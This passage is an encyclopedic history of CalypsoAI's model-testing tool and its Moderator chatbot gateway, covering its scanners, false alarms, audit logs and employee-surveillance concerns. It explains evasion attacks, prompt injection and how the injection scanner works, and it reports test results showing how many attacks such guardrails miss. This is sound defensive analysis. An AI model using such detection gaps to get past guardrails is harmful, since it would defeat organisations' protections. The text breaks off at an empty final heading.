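# CalypsoAI Moderator and the company's turn to generative AI

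## From testing models to controlling how employees use chatbots

CalypsoAI Moderator was a security product that checked and recorded what an organisation's employees sent to chatbots such as ChatGPT, and what the chatbots sent back. CalypsoAI, an American company founded in 2018, launched it in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Until then the company's business had been testing machine-learning models, largely for US national-security agencies. In 2025 F5, a Seattle company that sells software for running and protecting applications, bought CalypsoAI, and Moderator's successor is now called F5 AI Guardrails. Most of the public record on these products comes from CalypsoAI, its investors and its reseller, all of which had a commercial interest in them.

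A machine-learning model is a program that has learned a task from examples, such as finding a weapon in an X-ray image. A large language model (LLM) has learned from large amounts of text and produces text when given a request; ChatGPT runs on one. The user's request is the prompt, and the model's output is the response. A guardrail is a control outside or around the model that checks prompts or responses against rules. Guardrails can run in a gateway, which is software between users and models that prompts and responses must pass through.

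CalypsoAI has done two jobs with such models. The first is validating a finished model before deployment, so that an organisation knows under what conditions its own or a vendor's model will fail. The second is supervising people who use a model that someone else built and runs. When an employee pastes a contract into ChatGPT, the employer cannot inspect the internals of OpenAI's model, and even a perfect test report on the model would not show that the contract had left the company. The employer can, however, check the traffic between its employees and the chatbot.

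### VESPR Validate

Neil Serebryany, the founder, got the idea for the company while working at an American intelligence agency that ran spy satellites. He told Tomorrow's World Today in 2023 that the agency would have needed about two million analysts to go through everything the satellites sent back. AI was the obvious alternative, but nobody could explain how to make sure that no one was tampering with it. He wrote a white paper, and when nothing came of it, he started a company. Inknowvation's *(9) Trusted (Certified) AI*, an entry in a database of US research awards, records an early Navy contract from November 2019, worth $149,855, to propose ways to test and certify models. Axios' *AI security and ethics startup CalypsoAI lands $13 million in funding* reports that when the company raised that money in July 2020, it had 17 employees, had served paying customers for about a year, and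 focused on the federal government and financial services.

The product was VESPR, later called VESPR Validate. Users uploaded an algorithm and test data and got back a report on how the algorithm performed, as the company's director of product explained in GovCon Wire's *CalypsoAI’s Mitchell Sipus*. Serebryany told VentureBeat that customers needed to share only a subset of the model's training data. Developers could also run the tests from their own working environment through a software kit.

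The suite held more than 15 tests, according to *CalypsoAI Solutions for the Public Sector*, a page by the reseller Carahsoft. Some mimicked real-world conditions by degrading the test data with blur, compression, lower image quality or simulated bad weather. A model that reliably finds trucks in clear satellite pictures may miss them in fog, and it is useful to know how thick the fog has to be before that happens.

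Other tests simulated attacks on the model. In an evasion attack, the tester alters an input, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model produces a wrong output. In a model-inversion attack, the tester tries to recover sensitive training data from the model's outputs. CalypsoAI offered both in a statement on the website of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It ran attacks as "white box" tests, where the attacker can see the model's inner workings, and as "black box" tests, where the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. In the same statement, CalypsoAI advertised a gain of 60 to 80 times over manual testing but did not describe how it had measured this.

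CalypsoAI (2021) named the US Air Force and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) as early adopters, and its director of product later added the Coast Guard. A DHS programme called Screening at Speed was developing AI to move airport baggage through checks faster. It used VESPR Validate to test whether the models were reliable and could withstand deliberate deception, which matters because the person packing a bag may be an attacker. VentureBeat, which reported the work, gave no test results.

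Sources disagree about when VESPR came out. Paladin Capital Group, the investment firm that led CalypsoAI's funding rounds, dates the launch to 2020 in *Enabling safe and confident use of large language models and generative AI*, whereas CalypsoAI announced "the launch" on 10 June 2021. The product is plainly older than the announcement. In July 2020 Kovacs, in *AI Cybersecurity Company CalypsoAI Raises $13 Million*, already described a platform named Vespr that customers could use to create, test and deploy models. A month later the Air Force signed a $3.25 million contract, which Inknowvation also lists, to have Vespr, which CalypsoAI called its "flagship product", adapted to government needs. CalypsoAI most likely sold a first version in 2020 and launched a reworked one in June 2021, ten months into the Air Force contract. In the 2021 announcement, it credited "critical input from existing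 national security customers". By November of that year the product had the longer name VESPR Validate, which appears in CalypsoAI's *VESPR Validate* (2021).

### Moderator and its rivals

CalypsoAI (2023) announced Moderator on 21 April 2023 and listed the risks of staff using LLMs. Employees could leak confidential data, including personally identifiable information (PII) such as names, email addresses and Social Security numbers. The models could return false statements or malicious code. Employers had no audit trail of who had asked what. Employees might also give away their employer's intellectual property or unknowingly receive someone else's. Many organisations had banned chatbots over such worries, and CalypsoAI offered Moderator as an alternative to a ban.

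Paladin described the product as a monitoring engine, "implemented as a gateway", that could measure, flag and block an LLM's inputs and outputs. It worked with models from suppliers including OpenAI, Google and Cohere, according to SiliconANGLE's *CalypsoAI raises $23M to stop employees sharing sensitive data* (2023).

That report appeared on 27 June 2023, the day CalypsoAI announced a new $23 million round led by Paladin Capital Group. Lockheed Martin Ventures, the investment arm of the arms manufacturer, invested again, and Hakluyt Capital, Expeditions Fund and the sisters Anne and Susan Wojcicki joined. The round brought the total CalypsoAI had raised since 2018 to $38.2 million, about 60 per cent of which arrived within ten weeks of Moderator's launch. In the announcement, which Paladin also published, CalypsoAI said that financial institutions, insurers and government organisations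 had adopted Moderator, but it named none of them.

The April announcement also wrongly called Moderator "the only solution available to secure organizations using Large Language Models". On 6 March Netskope (2023), a network-security company, had shown its customers how to do much of the same work with their existing web gateway. An administrator could block any post to ChatGPT that contained PII, make the user confirm a warning before posting, or cap the length of a message. The gateway logged the user, the offending data and the username the person had used to sign in to ChatGPT. This took some manual set-up in March, but Netskope had a ready-made connector by May.

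The data-security firm Cyberhaven was further along. Dark Reading's *Employees Are Feeding Sensitive Biz Data to ChatGPT, Raising Security Fears* reported in March that the firm had detected and blocked risky inputs to ChatGPT from 4.2 per cent of the 1.6 million workers at its client companies. By mid-April Cyberhaven (2023) had a datasheet for Cyberhaven for AI, a product that recorded what employees pasted into tools like ChatGPT and could warn them or block the paste.

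One day before Moderator, a start-up called Patented.ai announced LLM Shield (ComplexDiscovery, *Safeguarding Sensitive Data and Intellectual Property from Large Language Models*, 2023). Employers could install it on their employees' browsers and choose how it responded to sensitive text, from a pop-up warning to masking the text to blocking it (Help Net Security, *Patented.ai releases LLM Shield to safeguard sensitive info from chatbots*).

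Other companies made claims similar to CalypsoAI's. LayerX, which sells a browser extension that blocks pasting into ChatGPT, described itself the same month as "the only solution that can effectively address the ChatGPT data protection gap". The Hacker News' *ChatGPT's Data Protection Blind Spots* (2023), the LayerX-contributed article that made this claim, argued that data-loss prevention (DLP) software, which detects confidential data and stops it from leaving an organisation, works on files and cannot govern text that someone types or pastes into a web page. Netskope had applied DLP rules to such text in a demonstration in March. In May, Arthur (2023), a company that monitors AI systems, introduced what it called "the first firewall" for LLMs.

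CalypsoAI could have defended a narrower claim. Netskope's demonstration and LayerX's extension dealt with what employees sent out, while CalypsoAI promised that Moderator would also catch incoming malicious code and help users check responses against sources. By June the company was calling Moderator the "first and most robust AI governance product available today". That claim is harder to refute, if only because there was no settled definition of an AI governance product.

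NVIDIA released NeMo Guardrails in the same weeks, on 25 April 2023. It sounds similar but does a different job. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia open-sources software to add guardrails to AI chatbots* (2023) described the free, open-source software as a framework for developers. For example, a developer building a chatbot to answer questions about a shop's products writes rules in a language called Colang and adds them to the bot's code. NVIDIA explains that when a customer types something, the software reduces the message to a short standard paraphrase, matches the paraphrase to a rule, plans what the bot should do next and generates the reply. The bot can then politely deflect questions that have nothing to do with the shop.

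NeMo Guardrails is easy to confuse with Moderator because NVIDIA also describes guardrails that sit between a user and an LLM. But NeMo Guardrails doesn't help a bank whose analysts open ChatGPT in a browser, because the bank has no access to ChatGPT's code and the analysts' prompts don't pass through a bot the bank has built. The bank needs a control between its employees and ChatGPT. So Netskope's gateway and Cyberhaven's monitoring refute CalypsoAI's claim, but NeMo Guardrails would not have done so even if it had appeared a week earlier.

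### Whether it was a pivot

CalypsoAI came close to saying that it had pivoted, or dropped one business for another. In its summary of a podcast interview with Serebryany, CalypsoAI (2024) wrote that the arrival of generative AI had "significantly shifted the company's focus and messaging". The two products differ in almost everything a buyer would notice.

| | VESPR Validate | Moderator |
|---|---|---|
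| Object of the check | A machine-learning model | Prompts and responses |
| Moment of the check | Before deployment | Every time someone uses a model |
| Main intended buyer | Government agencies | Large companies |
| What the buyer gets | A report on the model | Control over messages, and a log of them |

CalypsoAI still offered its older product, VESPR Validate, in 2023. In June, VentureBeat presented both it and Moderator as current products, and *Generative AI Safety Monitor Startup CalypsoAI Raises $23M* (2023) divided them by customer, with Moderator for enterprises and VESPR Validate for government. That division was not strict. CalypsoAI's statement to IARPA offers both products to an intelligence agency, with Moderator listed first, and the company had been selling to financial firms since before VESPR's official launch.

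CalypsoAI had also aimed to monitor models in use before it made Moderator. The Vespr of 2020 was supposed to help customers "validate, monitor and secure" their AI, and according to the IARPA statement, the company was still working on adding live monitoring for attacks to VESPR Validate. Moderator was different because it also let employers monitor their own staff, whereas an operator monitoring a baggage scanner's model is looking for errors and tampering in the model.

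Paladin's phrase "second product" describes CalypsoAI in mid-2023 more accurately than "pivot", which fits 2024. When CalypsoAI (2024) named a new chief executive that August, it described its business entirely in terms of generative AI and did not mention VESPR. The story of the company's origins had also begun to change by then. In 2023, Tomorrow's World Today introduced CalypsoAI as a company founded to make generative AI safe for enterprises. That would have been an unusual purpose four years before ChatGPT, and Serebryany's own account of the spy satellites, in the same interview, contradicts it.

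### From Moderator to F5 AI Guardrails

Moderator was CalypsoAI's main product for less than a year. On 19 March 2024, the company launched the CalypsoAI Platform, an online service (TMCnet, 2024). It included all of Moderator's capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *CalypsoAI Platform provides real-time LLM cybersecurity insights*. Besides covering employees' use of chatbots, the Platform had a programming interface that let companies connect applications they had built on their own or other companies' models, which made it partly a tool for developers.

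On 6 August 2024 Donnchadh Casey, the chief operating officer, succeeded Serebryany as chief executive, and Serebryany stayed on the board. Casey had come from the survey-software company Qualtrics only months before. Under him the company shifted towards Ireland. That autumn, The Irish Times' *Helping companies work with AI while keeping their corporate data safe* reported that the Dublin office had reached 50 people, a year ahead of plan, and would become joint headquarters with New York.

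F5 agreed to buy CalypsoAI on 11 September 2025 for $180 million, mostly in cash (CalypsoAI, 2025). That is about four times the $43.2 million that CalypsoAI had raised according to SiliconANGLE's *F5 boosts AI security capabilities with acquisition of CalypsoAI* (2025). John Maddison, F5's chief product officer, told SiliconANGLE that F5 had looked closely at about two dozen AI providers. He said F5 chose CalypsoAI for its protection of models in use and its red-teaming, in which swarms of software agents attack a model to find its weaknesses.

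F5 completed the purchase on 29 September and introduced two products the same day (F5, 2025). F5 AI Guardrails checks the traffic to and from models while people and programs use them, which is the same job as Moderator's on a larger scale. F5 AI Red Team simulates attacks on AI systems and reports where they fail. Whether or not it reuses VESPR's code, it does the kind of work CalypsoAI used to do for the Air Force, but on language models instead of image classifiers. F5 markets the two products for use together and says a customer can turn a weakness that Red Team finds into an active guardrail "with a few clicks".

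## How Moderator checked prompts and responses

Moderator checked text with scanners, each covering one kind of content, such as credit card numbers or computer code. According to *CalypsoAI*, a brief by the analyst firm Intellyx, the scanners could block sensitive data, source code and copyrighted text in prompts to an LLM, and malicious code in its responses. CalypsoAI's detailed manuals date from late 2024, after Moderator had become part of the CalypsoAI Platform, so the first release of April 2023 may have lacked some of the features they describe.

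### The path of a prompt

Suppose a bank employee wanted a chatbot to shorten a letter to a customer. She could open CalypsoAI's chat page and switch between the models her employer had approved, according to CalypsoAI's *Platform Overview*. The models available to her depended on her group. CalypsoAI's *Create a Group* explains that administrators could sort staff by role and give each group its own models and scanner settings.

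When the employee pastes in the letter and presses send, every active scanner checks the text before the platform passes it on. According to CalypsoAI's *Individual Scanners*, if a scanner finds a match in block mode, the platform does not send the prompt, and she sees a message explaining that it violates the policy. In audit mode, the platform sends the prompt without notifying her. The platform logs the event in both modes.

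If no scanner blocks the prompt, it goes to the external model, and the platform then checks the response before the employee sees it. This second check is useful because a harmless prompt can produce an unwelcome response. NGINX's *Secure LLM traffic with F5 AI Guardrails*, which documents the same flow in the current F5 product, gives the example of a user who asks for "a test SSN" (Social Security number). The prompt contains no such number and reaches the model, but the response includes one, so the user gets an error message instead.

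CalypsoAI called its scanners "bi-directional", but it described several of them, including those for PII and passwords, as checks on prompts. Its descriptions of the source-code scanners cover responses too. F5's *Creating a custom scanner* states that, in the current product, custom scanners created through the API check only prompts by default. An employer that wants responses checked should therefore look at each scanner's settings.

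A refusal can come from the gateway or from the model. The two may look much the same to an employee, but if the model refuses, any card number in the prompt has already reached the company that runs the model. In F5's *Lab 1*, a training exercise, learners send prompts containing invented card and Social Security numbers. F5 tells them that if the reply is "Sorry I can't assist with that", which is the model's own refusal, they have forgotten to switch the guardrail on.

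### Policy enforcement and data-loss prevention

The scanners served two purposes, policy enforcement and data loss prevention (DLP). Policy enforcement means applying any rule an organisation has made about the use of models, such as a ban on insulting language in prompts. DLP is narrower because it protects only confidential data, such as customers' Social Security numbers. The list of banned terms could serve either purpose, because each company using Moderator wrote its own and could include swear words or the code name of a merger.

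Rules could be set for the whole organisation or for individual groups. According to CalypsoAI's *Roles and Permissions Overview*, "Super Administrators" could turn scanners on or off, set their thresholds and allow or block access to models across the organisation. Group administrators controlled the settings of the groups they ran, according to CalypsoAI's *Assigning Administrator Status*. A company could therefore let only its lawyers paste contracts into a model.

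A group administrator with the right permission could change a scanner's sensitivity for their own team, which might leave the team with weaker checks than the organisation intended. CalypsoAI later added a way to enforce a scanner. According to the company, enforcing a scanner adds it to every project and prevents project members from editing it or turning it off.

CalypsoAI listed 12 scanners in the platform. Eight could block or audit: the banned-term list and the scanners for PII, source code, malicious code, legal text, secrets, prompt injection and toxic language. The other four could only audit, recording such things as the topic and mood of a prompt.

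A scanner can apply its policy correctly and still block legitimate work if the policy is wrong for the user. In the training exercise, for example, F5 expects its guardrails to block the prompt "Tell me how to legally avoid paying taxes". A bank might well want its customer-service chatbot to decline that request, but staff at an accountancy firm answer such questions as part of their job.

### How the scanners recognised content

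The PII scanner combined two methods, according to CalypsoAI's *Scanners*. For data with a strict format, such as email addresses and card numbers, it used regular expressions, which describe patterns of characters. A US Social Security number, for example, has three digits, then two, then four. Many other numbers fit that pattern, so the scanner also searched for words that would confirm the match and gave the match a confidence score. For data without a strict format, it used named-entity recognition, in which a trained model picks out things like people and places from text. CalypsoAI mentions this method only for street addresses, so it is unclear how the scanner found people's names, which it also covered by default.

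A sample expression in CalypsoAI's *How To Define Custom GenAI Scanners* matches text that contains both a number in the Social Security format and a phrase such as "social security number" or the abbreviation TIN, for tax identification number. Requiring this context keeps the expression from matching a nine-digit order number on its own. But the expression ignores capitalization and treats the dashes in the number as optional, so it would still match an order for tin cans with a nine-digit order number.

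The individual PII scanner covered phone numbers and street addresses from the United States, Britain and Canada, but not from Ireland, where CalypsoAI was building up its second headquarters. A separate package of PII scanners, which CalypsoAI described as "GenAI-powered", covered more kinds of data, including passport and driving-licence numbers.

For source code, administrators chose a sensitivity level and the programming languages to look for. They could also include import statements, which load code from elsewhere. CalypsoAI intended the scanner to keep a company's own code from leaving and to catch dangerous elements, such as outdated libraries, in code that a model returned. Keeping a company's code from leaving is difficult because recognising that a text is Python does not reveal who owns it. A company that blocked Python would stop its programmers from pasting in a valuable trading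 algorithm, but also from asking about a textbook exercise.

The secrets scanner searched for 158 known patterns. CalypsoAI used "secrets" mainly to mean credentials such as API keys, the strings of characters that let a program use an online service. Credentials suit pattern matching because many services issue them in a fixed format. The scanner would miss a confidential plan to buy a competitor, because such a plan has no fixed format. Customers could not edit the list of patterns, so they had to write their own rules to detect anything else.

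The legal scanner weighed the words in a prompt and their frequency, and estimated how likely the text was to belong to each of four classes: contracts, law, terms of service and licence agreements, and non-disclosure agreements. It added these probabilities and compared the sum with a threshold. Administrators could choose low, medium or high sensitivity, and higher sensitivity meant a lower threshold.

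CalypsoAI's manuals give no numbers for the thresholds, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a prompt scores 0.35 for contracts, 0.25 for law, 0.05 for terms of service and 0.05 for non-disclosure agreements. The scores add up to 0.70, so the scanner blocks the prompt at a threshold of 0.60 but lets it through at 0.80. A scanner that used only the highest score, 0.35, would let the prompt through at either threshold. Adding the scores therefore helps with text that is plainly legal but hard to assign to one class, such as a contract that quotes a statute at length.

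The scanner judged the prompt as a whole, and CalypsoAI warned that it would therefore not detect legal text that made up only a small part of a long prompt. It would probably stop an employee who pasted a whole contract, but not one who asked for a summary of a long email thread that included a confidential clause.

Prompt injection is text written to make a model disregard its instructions or safety rules. Employees can send such text unknowingly, because an attacker can hide it in a web page or a CV that they later paste into a chatbot. CalypsoAI's scanner used regular expressions to find known kinds of attack, alongside a classifier, a model that labels each prompt as either an injection or harmless. The scanner flagged a prompt if either method detected an injection. Using both methods catches more attacks than using either alone, but it also produces the false alarms of both.

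### Scanners that ask a language model

Customers could also build their own scanners. In the 2024 manual, CalypsoAI suggested making one for the name of a confidential project, testing it in an area called the Playground and deleting it once the project was no longer secret. The company's later documentation describes three types: keyword scanners, which look for exact words; regular-expression scanners, which look for patterns; and "GenAI" scanners, which ask a language model a yes-or-no question about the text.

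The customer writes only a description of the content to look for. The platform inserts it into a fixed instruction that tells the model to review the text and answer "yes" or "no" to whether it contains that content. In CalypsoAI's example, the description covers any mention of or request for internal company information in emails, including financial matters, and the prompt is "Can you summarize last quarter's revenue figures for our company?" The prompt contains no figures, and a keyword scanner that blocked "revenue" would also block a student's question about what revenue means. A language model can distinguish between the two questions, but it may still answer "yes" to the first even if the company published the figures weeks ago, because neither the description nor the prompt includes that fact.

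CalypsoAI limited descriptions to 250 tokens, a little under 200 English words. It advised customers to write in standard English and avoid words like "block", which might confuse the model. The description was supposed to define only the content, and the administrator decided separately whether the scanner would block or audit it.

GenAI scanners are flexible, but their yes-or-no answers leave little to adjust. An administrator who gets too many false alarms from the legal scanner can raise its threshold, but the main remedy for a GenAI scanner is to reword the description and test again. The later platform could also redact a prompt by replacing the matching words with asterisks and sending the rest. This worked only with keyword and regular-expression scanners, probably because a yes-or-no answer doesn't identify which words to replace.

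### False alarms

Any scanner in block mode can stop a prompt. CalypsoAI's *Configure Scanners (Admin Only)* describes block mode as prohibiting any prompt that contains the scanner's content. Small error rates therefore add up across scanners. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a company uses block mode for all eight default scanners that support it, that each wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless prompts, and that their errors are independent. A harmless prompt would pass all eight with a probability of 0.99 to the eighth power, or about 92.3 per cent, so the platform would block about 7.7 per cent of harmless prompts. If staff sent 10,000 harmless prompts a day, it would block about 770 of them.

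The scanners' errors are unlikely to be independent. A harmless prompt full of long numbers may set off both the PII scanner and the secrets scanner, and such overlap lowers the share of harmless prompts stopped. The platform would stop 1 per cent of them if all eight scanners made their mistakes on the same prompts, and 8 per cent if their mistakes never overlapped. Each custom scanner in block mode can raise the share.

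Audit mode avoids these interruptions but lets real leaks through. CalypsoAI's later documentation recommends it for "observation and tuning". It makes sense to run a new scanner in audit mode for a few weeks and count its false alarms before switching it to block.

### How accurate the scanners were

CalypsoAI claimed that its default scanners provided "approximately 80% security across standard needs", and repeated the figure in a later manual, *Scanners Overview (Admin Only)*. It did not explain on either page what it had measured. If the scanners caught 80 per cent of forbidden prompts, one in five would still get through, and a buyer would also need to know how many harmless prompts the scanners stopped. If CalypsoAI meant that the scanners covered 80 per cent of the content a typical customer worries about, the figure does not measure how well they detected it.

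The manuals fit the second meaning better, because CalypsoAI told customers they could improve on "the initial 80%" by adding custom scanners. A custom scanner covers a new kind of content but does not make the existing scanners more accurate. Nobody can check the claim without a definition, so a buyer should give it no weight.

Palit and Woods (2025), of the University of Edinburgh, independently tested one part of Moderator in *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*. They found 13 tools on the market in the summer of 2024, including Moderator, and were able to test seven. They wrote or generated 500 prompts for four imaginary applications, including a translation assistant and a chatbot with access to users' bank details. Of these, 379 were attacks, mostly prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its safety rules), and 121 were harmless. For comparison,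 they asked an ordinary language model, ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo, to label each prompt as malicious or benign.

| Tool | Attacks detected | Harmless prompts flagged | Delay per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalypsoAI Moderator | 30.0% | 8.2% | 0.25 s |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 36.4% | 6.6% | 0.35 s |
| Lakera Guard | 50.1% | 5.7% | 0.07 s |
| ProtectAI LLM Guard | 60.4% | 12.3% | 1.59 s |
| ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo | 93.9% | 43.8% | 0.35 s |

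A determined person can evade scanners like Moderator, which missed about 265 of the 379 attacks and flagged about 10 of the 121 harmless prompts. Lakera Guard, a direct competitor, did better on all three measures. Moderator's results hardly changed when the researchers put each application's instructions in front of the prompt. On an older public collection of 662 prompts it did somewhat better, detecting 44.4 per cent of attacks and flagging 7.2 per cent of harmless prompts. Palit and Woods suspect that the attacks in that collection were simpler and that some vendors had trained their tools on it. Moderator's detection rate also varied greatly with the source of the attacks, from more than 60 per cent for those generated by one program to zero for another's.

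The false-alarm rate is less certain than the detection rate. The test included only 121 harmless prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 5 and 15 per cent. The researchers designed 30 of those prompts to resemble attacks, so Moderator might raise fewer false alarms over ordinary office work. A different sensitivity setting could have changed both rates.

Even so, the result shows why false alarms matter so much when attacks are rare. Three-quarters of the test prompts were attacks, but Palit and Woods acknowledge that attacks are the minority in real use. If a company's staff sent 10,000 prompts and 10 were attacks, Moderator would catch three attacks and flag about 820 harmless prompts at the rates in the table. An administrator reviewing the flagged prompts would find one attack in roughly every 270.

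F5 has since published far better figures for Moderator's successor, F5 AI Guardrails. F5 (2026) reported in March that the testing company SecureIQLab had sent it 19,679 attacks in ten categories and that it blocked 19,356 of them, or 98.36 per cent. It blocked 99.33 per cent of prompt injection attacks. F5 commissioned the test but says it had no part in designing or running it.

The product has probably improved since 2024, but the two tests used different attacks, so their results cannot show by how much. F5's accounts of the SecureIQLab test do not mention any harmless prompts, and a guardrail that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. The accounts also give no figure for delay.

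A second SecureIQLab test combined AI Guardrails with F5's web application firewall. The firewall alone stopped 19 per cent of attacks on language models, and the two together stopped 97 per cent. They stopped 95 per cent of prompt injection attacks, so about one in 20 got through, compared with one in 150 in the first test. The choice of attacks evidently makes a large difference to the results. F5 reports 93.4 per cent "false positive avoidance" from this test, but for the web firewall and not for AI Guardrails.

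Five days before F5 announced these scores, its director of product marketing for AI wrote in *Setting the standard* (2026) that there were no broadly accepted, rigorous standards for evaluating whether AI security controls work. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* describes a method with 32 test scenarios that no vendor commissioned. The method could make it easier to compare products, but the document contains no results for AI Guardrails.

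None of these tests is much help to an employer worried about staff pasting customer records into ChatGPT. Palit and Woods tested attacks rather than leaks. AI Guardrails scored 99.01 per cent in SecureIQLab's "sensitive data leakage" category, but F5 describes that category as users trying to trick a model into revealing confidential information. No independent test appears to have measured how often the PII, secrets, source-code and legal scanners miss confidential data that an employee sends out by mistake.

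## What Moderator recorded about employees

When CalypsoAI launched Moderator in April 2023, it promised "comprehensive auditability trackers". An audit trail records who asked what, which checks ran and what came back. If a customer list leaks, for example, an employer can search the trail to find out whether anyone pasted the list into a chatbot. As with the scanners, the detailed manuals came later and describe the platform as it stood in 2024 and 2025.

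### Prompt History and Audit Logs

The platform kept two logs. Prompt History held the conversations. According to CalypsoAI's *Prompt History Overview (Admin Only)*, each entry contained the full text of the prompt, the time, and the result of every scanner that had checked it. If the prompt had reached a model, the entry also contained the full response. The log covered the chat page and any applications the company had connected to the platform.

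Super Administrators could filter the log by date, model, group or outcome, look up an employee's prompts by email address, and export the results as a spreadsheet file. CalypsoAI said the log was for monitoring users, adjusting scanners and gathering evidence of regulatory compliance. In a later guide, CalypsoAI recommended the log to anyone wondering, "Who asked for all the salaries?" *Prompt logs*, F5's guide to the current product, repeats that line.

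CalypsoAI's *Begin a Chat* explains that employees had their own list of past chats and could delete chats from it. The page does not say whether deleting a chat also removed it from the employer's log.

Audit Logs recorded what people did to the platform itself. CalypsoAI's *Audit Logs Overview (Admin Only)* lists changes to system settings, user accounts, API tokens, groups, scanners and models. If Prompt History showed that a contract had gone to an outside model without setting off the legal scanner, Audit Logs could show that an administrator had turned that scanner off earlier. A company could also feed these logs into the software its security team used to collect records from other systems.

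CalypsoAI states that Audit Logs track "all actions in the platform", but nearly all its examples are changes. It does not say whether the log recorded an administrator reading a colleague's prompts. This gap matters because administrators had full access to all users' prompts, as CalypsoAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms. Without such a record, an employer would find it hard to catch an administrator who read prompts merely out of curiosity.

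### The dashboard

The dashboard showed statistics on this activity. CalypsoAI's *Navigating the Dashboard* explains that an administrator could choose a period of up to six months and limit the figures to one group, one model or one employee. Some graphs described the system, including each model's usage and response time. Others showed the share of prompts on topics administrators had marked as unrelated to business, the sentiment of a user's prompts, and the share of responses someone had verified.

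CalypsoAI's later manual, *Dashboard Overview (Admin Only)*, gives reasons for most of these graphs. Figures on use and delay could help a company decide which models to retire or upgrade. If one scanner went off constantly, it might need adjusting, or staff might not know the rule. The dashboard also ranked users by how many of their prompts were blocked, which CalypsoAI thought could point to a need for training or for "investigation of more serious risk-based issues".

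The ranking could easily mislead, because it counted blocked prompts without allowing for how many prompts each person sent. If the scanners wrongly block 2 per cent of harmless prompts, an employee who sends 1,000 harmless prompts in a month will have about 20 blocked, while a colleague who sends 50 will have about one. The first employee will look more suspicious even though neither has done anything wrong. A manager has to read the employee's prompts in Prompt History to find out whether they were harmless.

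### Human verification

At the launch, CalypsoAI had also promised "human verification and sourcing capabilities" to address models' false statements. In June 2023 SiliconANGLE reported that Moderator could ensure that all outputs were verified, "helping increase accuracy".

According to CalypsoAI's *Using the Chat Feature*, employees marked a response as true or false by clicking one of two icons, and could add a link to a source and a comment. Administrators could make verification mandatory.

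The record showed that an employee had judged the response, and perhaps which source they had used, but not whether the response was accurate. CalypsoAI does not describe any check of the employee's verdict, and people often ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer. The verdict also applied to the whole response, so an employee had no good option for a summary with nine correct dates and one wrong one. If verification was mandatory, the dashboard could show a high verification rate even if staff had clicked "true" without checking, to get on with their work.

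The link was the most useful part because it let a second person repeat the check. If a wrong figure reached a client, the employer could see whether anyone had looked it up and where. CalypsoAI's later manuals for the chat page and the dashboard do not mention verification, so CalypsoAI may have dropped the feature.

### A blocked prompt in the employer's log

Suppose the bank employee who wants a letter shortened pastes in a version with the customer's name, address and card number. The PII scanner, set to block mode, detects the card number, so the platform does not send the prompt to the outside model.

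The employer's log may still keep the text of a blocked prompt. F5's *Getting prompt logs* includes a sample entry for a blocked prompt from June 2025. The entry contains the prompt's text, the user's ID, the time and the scanner's result, but the field for the model's response is empty. The sample prompt is only "Hello world", but in the bank's case the prompt field would contain the letter.

The bank has therefore kept the card number from the model's supplier but created another copy of it. Prompt History showed blocked prompts by default, so a Super Administrator first saw the texts that the company had considered too sensitive to send. F5 also gives customers a short script that retrieves all users' blocked prompts, up to 1,000 per page.

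The copy may also be outside the bank. In the hosted version of the current product, F5 processes prompts and responses on the customer's behalf, according to its privacy statement (2025), which does not cover parts of the product that customers host themselves. CalypsoAI encrypted its databases and backups, which helps protect against a thief who steals the stored files but not against an administrator authorized to open them.

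Some other products limit what administrators see. F5's *AI Assistant Audit Console* describes a different F5 product, whose log masks personally identifiable information by default. The security company Palo Alto Networks shows most administrators a sanitised version of each prompt, according to its *GenAI Prompt Logging*. Only people in senior roles can open the original, and they must first acknowledge a warning. CalypsoAI's guide to Prompt History states that the log showed the complete prompt, and it describes no masking.

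### Keeping or deleting the log

The platform stored Prompt History automatically. Administrators could turn storage off or have the platform purge the log at an interval they set in weeks, as CalypsoAI's *Disable /Purge Prompt History* explains. They could also mark individual entries "Retain" to exempt them from the purge.

Deleting the log protects customers and employees but destroys evidence. F5's *AI observability* argues that organisations must be able to prove that they enforced their controls consistently over time. An administrator also needs the text of a blocked prompt to tell whether it contained a real card number or a long order number. If the bank purges its log every four weeks and a customer complains in week ten, the relevant entry will be gone unless someone already knew it was important and marked it.

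However, much of the evidence does not require the text. To show that the PII scanner blocked a prompt at 10.15 on 3 March, a company needs only the time, the user, the scanner and the result. UiPath, which sells automation software, offers a setting that keeps these details for each entry and discards the prompt and output. CalypsoAI's manual describes one switch and one purge period for all of Prompt History. An employer that wanted to delete the text after a month but keep the scanner results for years would itself have had to export the log and remove the text.

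### Scanners that recorded but never blocked

Four of the default scanners could only audit. According to CalypsoAI, the sentiment scanner assessed the emotional tone of a prompt and could "derive a user's current mood" and identify content that might indicate "potential workplace issues". The demographic scanner looked for terms related to ethnicity, sexual orientation, disability, politics, religion and the like. The named-entity scanner tracked the people, organisations and places that users mentioned, and the topic scanner tracked subjects unrelated to business.

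An employer could have good reasons to use some of Moderator's scanners. A bank working on a secret takeover would want to know if prompts mentioned the target. A company might want to know whether its recruiters were asking a chatbot to sort applicants by age. Off-topic prompts cost money, since suppliers commonly charge for use. CalypsoAI gave a vaguer reason for the sentiment scanner, saying the results could be important for decisions about "resource allocation, as well as security and risk management".

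Employees also have an interest in what the log records about them. An employee might ask a chatbot how to request time off for medical treatment or how to join a union. Neither question endangers the employer's secrets, but Prompt History would store both, and a Super Administrator could find them by searching for the employee's email address. CalypsoAI's scanners did not cover health information, so they would probably have let the medical question through.

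The sentiment scanner could also misjudge the employee, because it analysed the text of the prompt and people often paste in text that someone else wrote. An employee who spends all day asking a chatbot to summarise angry complaint letters might always appear to be angry.

Security auditing becomes workplace surveillance when the employer uses the record to learn about the employee rather than to protect data. The bank can learn from a blocked card number that customer data nearly leaked, but it can't learn that from a six-month graph of one person's mood. The demographic and named-entity scanners could serve either purpose. Department-wide figures might reveal biased hiring, while the same figures for one employee might reveal her religion or the clinic she asked about.

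CalypsoAI seems to have at least partly recognised the problem, since it described the sentiment scanner as available "where allowed". Its 2025 guide to the dashboard does not mention sentiment or off-topic prompts, though this does not prove that the company had removed them. The dashboard still ranked users by blocked prompts, a feature CalypsoAI introduced with the words "See who's tripping the alarms most often".

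### The law on monitoring workers

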